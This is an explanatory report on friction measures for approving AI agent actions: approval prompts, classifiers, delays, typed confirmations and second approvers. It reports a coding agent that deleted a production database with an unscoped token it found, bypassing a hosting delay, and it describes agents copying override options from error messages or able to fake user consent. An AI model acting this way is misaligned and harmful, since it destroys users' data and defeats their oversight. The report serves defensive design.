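# Deliberate friction for high-stakes AI agent actions: delays, typed confirmation, re-authentication and second approvers

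## What deliberate friction is and which errors it is meant to stop

Deliberate friction is the extra time, effort or people that designers require before an action can go ahead. A hosting company uses it when it makes customers type a project's name before deleting the project, and a bank uses it when it holds a large payment until the next day. Hospitals, railways and the teams who run large computer systems have relied on similar measures for decades. These measures have a new use now that companies let AI agents act on live systems. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, making payments or sending messages. A chatbot can write a deletion command for a person to run, but an agent can run it itself.

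Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old test data. The agent finds two databases with similar names and proposes a command that would delete the wrong one, the live production database that holds the company's customer records. A person could step in at several points between that proposal and the loss of the records.

### From proposal to execution

Systems that run agents commonly sort proposed actions before anyone sees them. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), deny rules first block some actions, allow rules then let low-risk actions run, and whatever remains goes to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Reading a file can therefore go ahead without review. Deleting a production database is hard to undo and could do great damage, so a sensible rule either blocks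 it or sends it to a person. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, a language model does the sorting instead. It answers a list of questions, such as whether the action could cause irreversible changes or affect other people, and the user must approve the action if any answer is yes. Both methods can misclassify a harmful action as harmless, in which case it runs without anyone reviewing it.

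The developer in the example now sees an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The simplest version shows the action and waits for a yes or no. Some products also let the approver attach comments or change the proposal. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts also differ in what a single yes covers, which may be one literal command, one use of a tool, or a batch of related actions that the designers grouped to reduce interruptions.

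The software has to pause an action and keep it unchanged while the approver decides. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes one way to do this. The system saves a snapshot of the proposed call, including its parameters, the things they refer to and a risk assessment. It then sends the request to whoever has authority to approve it and suspends that line of work while the agent continues with other tasks. If the approver agrees, execution resumes from the snapshot, so the command that runs is the one the approver saw. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the refusal and the approver's reason.

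Approval systems also need a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. Under *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for companies that run many agents, the action is either stopped or left on hold, depending on the organisation's settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves that treatment for high-risk and irreversible actions. For medium-risk ones, it suggests notifying the user and going ahead unless they cancel within a short window, perhaps 30 seconds. If deleting a production database were classed as medium-risk by mistake, the deletion would go through if the developer was away during that window.

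A prompt can also reach the right person and still give them very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts tend to show the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Friction adds time and attention but no information, which limits all the measures described below. A longer wait does not help an approver who cannot tell from the prompt which database the command will delete.

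After approval, the command goes to the company that hosts the database, which may have its own safeguards, such as a confirmation page or a waiting period before deleting anything. These safeguards cover only the routes where the company has installed them, and an agent may use another, as one did when it deleted the database of a firm called PocketOS.

### Slips and mistaken judgments

To see which of the developer's possible errors friction would stop, we can sort them in the usual way, which comes from Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, and James Reason, a British psychologist. Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defined a slip as doing something unintended. The person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly. His example in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) is a man who pours milk into his coffee and then puts the cup in the refrigerator, which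 is the correct action applied to the wrong object.

A mistaken judgment is a wrong intention correctly carried out. Norman and Reason call this a mistake, but everyday English also uses that word for slips, so the longer name is clearer. Someone who transfers their savings to a caller they believe is their bank has made a mistaken judgment. They enter the account number and amount they intended, and they press the button on purpose.

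In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason gives a test for telling slips and lapses from planning errors. One asks whether the person intended to act, then whether the action went as planned, then whether it achieved what the person wanted. An action that departed from the plan is a slip, or a lapse if the person forgot a step. If the action went as planned but didn't achieve its aim, the error was in the planning. The test doesn't depend on how much harm results. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the ordinary dose, without knowing that such patients need an adjusted one, has made a planning error. Both errors can harm the patient, but they need different remedies.

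In the database example, a developer who reads the command and decides to refuse it, but hits the wrong button, has slipped. A developer who approves the command because they think the named database is the test copy has misjudged. The agent's choice of the wrong database is a separate error, which the approver is there to catch.

An ordinary confirmation ("Are you sure?") works better against slips than against mistaken judgments, because only the person who slipped is surprised to see it. Norman also objects that the question arrives just after people have asked for the action, when they are most certain they want it. That objection applies only partly to agents. The developer asked for a tidier system, not this particular command, and so has less reason to feel certain about it. But a developer who has watched the agent get forty commands right may feel certain about the next one for that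 reason.

### What each form of friction demands

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, describe design friction as constraints that slow, interrupt or redirect an otherwise effortless workflow. They classify these constraints by what changes in the interface. For approvals, it is more useful to classify them by what the approver must provide, because that largely determines which errors a constraint can stop.

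A forced delay is a wait before someone can confirm an action or before the action takes effect. If the confirm button stays grey for ten seconds, the approver has time to read the request. If a deletion happens two days after approval, the approver may never think about it again, but colleagues have time to notice a mistake and cancel. This second kind of delay works much like an undo button that expires, and it can catch an error of judgment that the approver would have repeated however long they looked at the prompt.

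A typed confirmation requires the approver to enter specific text, usually the name of the thing they are about to delete. Norman observes that people confirming a deletion tend to think about the action and overlook the object, and typing the name of the production database draws their attention to the object. The designer Aza Raskin doubts that this works. In *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, he argues that when the game Guild Wars makes players type a character's name to delete it, the task draws their attention to the typing and away from the question of whether to delete. If an AI agent makes the request and the typed name is just another field in it, the agent can fill in the name, and the text does not show who supplied it.

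**Step-up authentication** requires fresh proof of identity, such as a fingerprint, a password or a one-time code, for one sensitive action inside a session that is already logged in. It is meant for cases where the wrong party holds the session, such as a thief with a stolen login, a passer-by at an unlocked laptop, or an agent working under its user's account. It confirms that the right person is present but not that they understand the request, so a victim who believes a scam caller is their bank will still pass the check.

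A two-person rule requires a second authorised person, the second approver, to consent to an action. If the system keeps the two sets of permissions separate, neither one person working alone nor an agent acting in that person's name can meet this requirement. The rule is also the most direct protection against mistaken judgment, because the second approver may know something the first does not. This protection depends largely on the second approver's independence, since a colleague who sees only the same cryptic command and trusts the first approver adds little more than a signature.

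**A physical or spoken act.** In pointing-and-calling, an operator points at a signal or gauge and says its state aloud. In read-back, the person receiving an instruction repeats it while the person who gave it listens for any difference. Norman describes a similar practice with aviation checklists, in which one person reads out the item, another carries it out, and the reader then checks the result. These practices tie the confirmation to what is being confirmed, because it is hard to point at a gauge without looking at it. Requiring a developer to read the full database name aloud to a colleague would be similar, although software for agents rarely has an obvious place for this step.

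A company can combine these demands, for example by requiring a colleague's consent and a fingerprint and then holding the deletion for a day. Each added step also burdens every legitimate deletion.

### Habituation, stops and bypass

Most actions a competent agent proposes should be approved. People who have approved many of them answer each new prompt faster and look at it less, which is called habituation. Raskin describes it as the hands learning "close" and "click" as one continuous gesture. He thinks the habit is mostly good, since it spares people from thinking about questions whose answer is nearly always the same. It does harm when a rare prompt that should be refused looks like all the others. Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) advises designers to keep confirmation dialogs for serious or irreversible consequences, because people who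 must confirm routine actions learn to do it automatically. Norman notes that skilled people are more prone to slips than novices, because they carry out familiar tasks without conscious attention.

One response to habituation is to make the safeguard harder to get past. A person can dismiss a soft stop, such as a warning with a "continue anyway" button, but not a hard stop. For example, some cash machines release the money only after the customer takes back the card, so a forgetful customer can't take the money and leave the card behind. For an agent, a rule that denies production deletions is a hard stop, and so is a two-person rule for anyone acting alone. Hard stops don't depend on the attention of the person they stop, but they also block legitimate exceptions, so somebody has to provide a way around them.

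A bypass is a setting, habit or route that lets an action avoid the friction. Norman describes how some train drivers tied down the spring-loaded control meant to stop the train if they collapsed, and how people tape over warning lights or disconnect alarms that go off too often. With agents, a bypass can be a menu option, informally called "YOLO mode", that lets every action through without a prompt. A bypass can also be officially approved, as with break-glass access, an emergency override that grants access immediately and records it for later review.

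An agent can even bypass approval by rewriting the configuration that determines when it must ask. To prevent this, the coding agents for scientific computing described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) may edit files in the user's project folders without a prompt, but always need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory.

### Two rival claims

Supporters and critics of friction largely agree about habituation but draw opposite conclusions from it. Supporters claim that friction restores deliberation. *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (2016) argues for "microboundaries", small obstacles that disrupt "mindless" interaction and prompt a moment of reflection. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) traces related design work on "positive friction", which treats small intentional slowdowns as a way to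 interrupt automatic responses and encourage more effortful reasoning. On this view, an approver who clicks yes without reading is able to judge the command but has not been made to stop.

Critics claim that friction only annoys people until they switch the safeguard off. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a column for software developers, calls confirmation dialogs "completely ineffective" because users have seen so many that they no longer notice what the dialogs warn about. Platt and Raskin would both replace the warning with undo. That is hard to argue with where undo exists, and Norman also calls it perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the damage of an error. But Norman grants that undoing is not always possible. Undo cannot recover a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn, or a deleted production database with no recent backup. The remaining disagreement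 is about actions like these.

The claims imply different patterns in the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse when asked to approve them. If friction restores deliberation, the catch rate should rise when friction is introduced and stay up after people have encountered it many times. If friction only annoys people, any rise should be small or short-lived, and bypass should spread. Both could happen at once, with people reviewing carefully on the guarded route while more and more actions go through the unguarded one. A high catch rate would then be misleading, because it covers only the actions that people were asked to approve.

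How often people encounter friction may matter as much as its form. Two of Raskin's objections to typed confirmation are that it is annoying and slow, but he admits in A List Apart that these hardly apply to Guild Wars, because players seldom delete a character. An agent, by contrast, can show its user hundreds of prompts in a single session.

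## Approval prompts in Claude Code: what people caught and what they switched off

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. In what is now called Manual mode, it stops and asks for approval before most of these actions, and the developer can approve with one click. The prompt requires no wait, typing or second person, so it serves as a baseline for judging added friction.

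In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts for most subscribers with an automated check called auto mode. It defended the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports a controlled test of how well people use the prompts and data on how many avoid them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

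Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Counting the testers' refusals as well would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

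Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with habituation within a single session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command would appear.

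The result also doesn't show why people approved the command. Some testers probably never read it. Others may have read it and decided that nothing in a test environment could matter much. A forced delay might help the first group but would do little for the second.

### What users approve and what they turn off

Anthropic's data from real use show that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, had put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

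Anthropic contrasts this with users' rejection of 39% of Claude Code's plans, which outline the work it intends to do. The company takes the gap as evidence that people scrutinise plans more than individual commands. That is plausible, but a developer can reject a plan just because they would rather do the job another way, so the two rates measure somewhat different things. Repeated approval is also hard to interpret. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

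The settings data are easier to interpret because they record people removing the prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts the share of users who allow every shell command at 5%. Another 43% have rules that allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Those rules are nearly as broad, since a Python script can delete a directory too.

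In addition, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do limited damage, and some of the 25% may be sessions of that kind. Rules that deny an action still apply in bypass mode, and Claude Code still asks before commands that it recognises as deleting critical directories, unless the user turns that prompt off too. However, bypass mode is a standing setting, unlike a hospital's emergency override, which staff invoke for a particular patient.

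Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

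Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general, but they describe real work, which the testers in Anthropic's study were not doing.

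Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings and two other types of action without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic had a product change to justify when it published these results, and it sells both the prompt and the classifier that replaced it. It does not list the dangerous commands it used, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. In the mock environment, testers had a paid task to finish and none of their own code at stake, so they had less reason to stop than a developer whose company could lose its customer records. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The first effect seems likely to be larger, which would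 make 13.6% an underestimate for serious work, but the study doesn't show which is larger.

It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he is concerned about the 11% of commands that the classifier missed, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

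In an independent experiment with a similar prompt, people caught unsafe requests at more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. The 20 participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests, or 45%.

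Differences between the two settings probably explain much of this. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review requests, about half of which were bad, and made only a dozen decisions each. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and met one bad request among many good ones. A developer supervising an agent all afternoon is closer to the testers' situation. One-click prompts have no single catch rate, and 13.6% is a better guide to long sessions with rare dangers than to short, focused reviews.

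Hossain and colleagues also varied what the prompt showed, in four steps:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
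| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better-informed reviewers took about twice as long as those with the short description, although no one forced them to wait. They also turned down slightly more legitimate requests. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from organising it is uncertain, since the range of plausible values includes zero. The experiment suggests that a prompt, unlike a greyed-out button, can slow people down by giving them something worth reading.

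Anthropic has some evidence from real sessions too. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often such harm occurs overall.

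### Harm that people reported

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026, of which 97 concerned Claude Code. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

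These counts can't yield a catch rate, because people rarely complain publicly about a prompt that worked, and no one knows how many uneventful sessions ran with prompts off. The reports do show that harm has occurred after people turned protections off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm where the outcome was known, 40% involved losses that the user could not fully recover.

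The same study also shows how one approval can let later actions skip the prompt. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, proposed a small script to replace a word in a single file, and its prompt offered to stop asking about that kind of editing command. A user who accepts also permits edits to many other files, perhaps without noticing.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Auto mode removes approval prompts from most actions and has a software classifier check them instead. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, which closes one of the most common bypass routes. Anthropic reports that auto mode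 users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The difference may reflect work lost to prompts, though it could also arise because keen users adopted auto mode first.

The classifier also misses unsafe actions, and its miss rate, like people's, depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on tasks where the user's aim was clear but its limits were vague. For example, an instruction to cancel old jobs might leave the agent to work out which jobs belonged to the user. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because it doesn't send every kind of action to the classifier. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues built these cases to be hard and tested a single model, and they caution against comparing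 their result with Anthropic's own miss rate of 17%, which came from 52 real incidents. Anthropic has since revised the classifier.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined for its March post, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A person may still be needed because sometimes only the user knows whether they meant the test database or the production one. Anthropic wrote in that post that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

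That advice depends on careful review, and most of the testers did not carefully review a one-click prompt. Approvers may do better when prompts are rare, as they are in auto mode, which returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for those prompts.

### Counting the actions nobody saw

To estimate how many harmful actions people stop overall, one must adjust the catch rate for those that ran without a prompt:

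effective catch rate = (1 − share of actions that bypass the prompt) × catch rate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions and 25% bypass the prompt. Those 250 run without review. People see the other 750 and refuse 13.6% of them, or 102, so they catch about 10% of all the harmful actions.

Suppose a designer adds friction, such as a forced wait or a typed confirmation, and it doubles the catch rate to 27.2%. If bypassing stays at 25%, people stop 204 of the 1,000 harmful actions. But the friction may also lead people to turn the prompts off. If bypassing rises to 62.5%, people see only 375 of the harmful actions and refuse 102, the same number as without the added friction.

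| Situation | Bypass the prompt | Catch rate | Effective catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click prompt | 25% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| One-click prompt, after 50 prompts | 25% | 5% | 3.8% |
| Friction doubles the catch rate, bypass unchanged | 25% | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| Friction doubles the catch rate, bypass rises | 62.5% | 27.2% | 10.2% |

By the same formula, friction that multiplies the catch rate by k reduces harm as long as the share of actions that still reach a person stays above 1/k of what it was. Here, if friction doubled the catch rate, that share could fall from 75% to 37.5% before the benefit disappeared, so friction that people merely dislike could still be worth having. But with 25% of actions bypassing the prompt, even reviewers who caught everything would stop only 75% of the harm.

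The calculation is illustrative because its two inputs come from different populations: the 13.6% from paid testers in a mock environment, and the 25% from real users. The 25% is also the share of sessions that started in bypass mode, not the share of actions that skip a prompt. Allow rules would raise the share of actions, and it would also differ if long, unattended sessions were more likely to run in bypass mode. The formula also assumes that harmful actions are equally common among actions that trigger a prompt and those that skip it.

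A company that adds friction to its own agents can replace both inputs with better ones if it logs, for the same people over the same months, which actions ran without a prompt and which harmful actions the approvers refused. Few developers seem to have such records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

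## The PocketOS database deletion: a 48-hour delay that did not cover the agent's route

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database. Railway, which hosted the database, already held deletions made on its website for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent used a different route.

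### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. He wrote that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system that PocketOS kept for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage disk that holds a database's files.

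To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on a customer's account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The request was to delete a volume identified by a long code. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

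When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That would make the deletion a mistaken judgment, but a model writes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not reflect what produced the action. The agent also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) adds that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such instruction and quotes the agent admitting that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

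Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Someone may have approved the deletion command without reading it, or it may have run without anyone seeing it. Either way, Railway was the last party that could have delayed the deletion.

### Why the delay did not act

Before the incident, Abdelwahab explained in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects, collected changes in a list that the customer reviewed before applying them. For a destructive change, such as deleting a volume, Railway's server checked that the customer was an administrator and asked for a second login factor if they had set one up. The deletion then waited 48 hours. But a program using the API needed only a valid token, and the deletion ran immediately.

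Railway had a reason to keep the API simple. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, his post about the incident, that deployment scripts rely on the API to do what they ask once they have authenticated. A script that runs overnight can't answer a confirmation dialog. This explains why the API had no confirmation step but not why it had no delay, since a script can request a deletion and move on while the deletion is pending.

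Railway's staff also knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer found two volumes attached to the same database service and deleted one through the API to resolve the conflict, but that volume held the production data. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked whether Railway could recover it. A staff member replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

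That thread complicates Railway's explanation of the later incident. Announcing its fix on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), the company argued that a person hesitates before a bad command, whereas an agent goes on to the next tool. But the customer on 13 April doesn't mention an agent, and as far as the thread shows, a person made the same kind of error through the same unguarded route. The delay applied only in the dashboard, where people already have the most chances to reconsider, and covered no deletions through the API. Agents made this gap more dangerous because they mostly work through APIs and command lines.

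### Two accounts of the damage

Crane and Railway disagreed about the token, the backups and whether the data could be recovered.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full control. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed. A customer could create a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could restrict a project token to a single environment. The token the agent found covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process of creating a token did not make these options obvious.

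Both can be largely right, because Railway's narrower tokens were limited in where they worked, and Crane also wanted limits on what they could do. A token confined to staging should not have been able to delete a production volume. But none of the three kinds of token, as Abdelwahab describes them, would have let PocketOS manage domains without also letting it delete volumes. A writer for the Daily WTF, a site about software failures, created a project token and reports in *Empty Pockets* that Railway neither warned him how much the token could do nor offered a way to restrict it. Railway did refuse some deletions by token. In a support thread called *API token cannot perform service delete*, a customer complained that his tokens could create services but not delete them and, like Crane, asked for tokens limited to particular operations.

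Crane believed that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so that one request destroyed both. He quoted the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. Abdelwahab says that the request also deleted the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, which shows that a copy survived somewhere, but Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used.

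But PocketOS could not see or restore the backup itself, so it was of little use that weekend. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. He restored the three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived at rental counters to collect cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was safe, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. PocketOS therefore seems to have lost about three days of work and very little data. Nobody in the public thread from 13 April reports that the earlier customer got anything back, which suggests that recovery depended on special effort by Railway that customers could not count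 on.

### Holding every deletion for 48 hours

Railway changed the API within a week so that it holds volume deletions for 48 hours, as the dashboard did. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. Abdelwahab's earlier post shows how the delay works:

1. **Schedule.** The system marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away and starts a background process that can survive a server crash while it waits.
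2. **Notify.** It emails the project's administrators that a deletion is pending.
3. **Allow cancellation.** If someone cancels during the wait, the system clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
4. **Execute.** If nobody cancels, a separate process detaches the volume from the services that use it, destroys the data on disk and cleans up the database records.

In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, an error during the scheduled process clears the deletion time, so the volume normally survives. But an earlier check deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if it is missing the user or the list of dashboard changes. A direct API request doesn't go through the dashboard's list of changes, which may be why the agent's request skipped the delay, although Railway hasn't confirmed this. It would be safer to hold any deletion request with missing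 details.

The delay would almost certainly have saved PocketOS its lost weekend. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left him nearly two days to click a link. But a delay helps only if someone notices before the window closes, and Crane noticed quickly because the database was in constant use. If the agent had deleted an archive that PocketOS opened once a month, the email might have been the only warning, and a window that opened on Friday afternoon would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopened.

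The fix soon caused problems for customers. In August 2026 one of them, meirelon, tried to delete a leftover volume that cost about two cents a month. The API and the command-line tool both reported the volume deleted, but it still appeared in the list, so meirelon tried again in several ways, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting the service. The support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows that the first attempt had worked and the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. Meirelon pointed out that a message such as "queued for deletion" would have let them stop after the first attempt instead of the fifth. Volumes with no service attached also didn't appear in the dashboard, so the only visible way to cancel a deletion was the link in the email.

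Another customer went through much the same sequence that month and finally asked Railway to delete the volume by hand (alfer-svg, 2026, *Detached volume cannot be deleted*). Railway's support bot replied that the window "cannot be shortened" and that staff could not speed it up. This makes the delay a strong protection, because an agent or a thief with a stolen token can't persuade support to waive it, but a customer who has stored someone's personal data by mistake also has to wait two days for it to be deleted.

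These are only two complaints, and neither customer lost anything. The main problem was safety, because the customers responded to an unexplained delay by issuing more deletions. The second customer had a live production volume with a similar name in the same project and warned Railway's staff not to touch it. Clearer messages could remove most of this risk without shortening the wait.

The hold also covers only the deletion of volumes. An agent that can log in to the database itself can erase every table with a database command, and the volume will remain in place with nothing in it. The three routes compare as follows:

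| Route | Before the incident | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume in the dashboard | Held for 48 hours | Held for 48 hours |
| Delete the volume through the API | Immediate | Held for 48 hours |
| Erase the tables with a database command | Immediate | Immediate |

Friction has to cover every route to the same loss, because an agent that meets an obstacle on one may take another.

### When a program types the confirmation

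Crane's first demand after the incident was a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this demand, because an agent can enter the name as easily as the volume's code. An agent cannot answer a message on Crane's phone unless it has access to the phone.

The best-known typed confirmations have the same weakness. GitHub's website requires people to type a repository's name before deleting it, and Amazon's web console does the same for storage buckets. A program that deletes either one through an API has to include the name anyway, to identify what to delete.

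Amazon's key management service has no command that deletes an encryption key immediately, because losing a key makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable. Whether customers use the website or the API, they have to schedule the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, and the key stops working in the meantime. Any system that still needs the key therefore fails while the customer can still cancel. That failure is harder to miss than Railway's email, which somebody has to read.

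At least one tool tries to detect agents and make them get the user's permission. Prisma makes software that developers use to manage databases from their code. Its command for resetting a database, which erases all the data, has a "force" option that skips the usual confirmation. According to Burk's (2025) *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, the command-line tool now checks whether one of several well-known agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, is running it, and if so, it won't reset the database without explicit permission. The error message, described in Sundarani's (2026) *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, instructs the agent to stop, explain to the user what it was about to do and why it can't be undone, and continue only once it can pass back the user's consent in a setting that the tool reads when it starts.

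Prisma's tool requires the user's consent, but the agent supplies it. According to Prisma's documentation, once the user agrees, the agent fills in the setting and runs the command again. The documentation describes no check on whether the user actually agreed, so an agent that made up the consent would apparently get through. Sundarani therefore advises developers to add a written rule that the agent must never approve its own actions. PocketOS also had written rules, and they did not prevent the deletion. Prisma's check probably still does some good, because it interrupts the agent just before a dangerous command and gives it a clear reason to ask the user, and many agents will. Neither Burk nor Sundarani reports how often agents ask.

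The wording of an error message can undermine the check behind it. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for Prisma, Madden (2026) blames older tools whose error messages named the option that would skip the warning. An agent trying to finish its task then used that option. According to Prisma's *Error reference*, a general "yes" option no longer counts as consent in its newer tools. For some actions, however, the error message gives the exact text to supply instead, so a program that reads the message can copy the text into its next attempt.

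A typed confirmation can still catch some of an agent's errors if the server checks the text against its own records. Suppose Railway's API had required the name of the environment as well as the volume's ID. If the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, it would have entered "staging", and the server could have refused because the volume belonged to production. This would test the agent's belief about the target, but it wouldn't show whether a human had consented. It would also fail if the refusal named the correct environment, since the agent could enter that name and try again.

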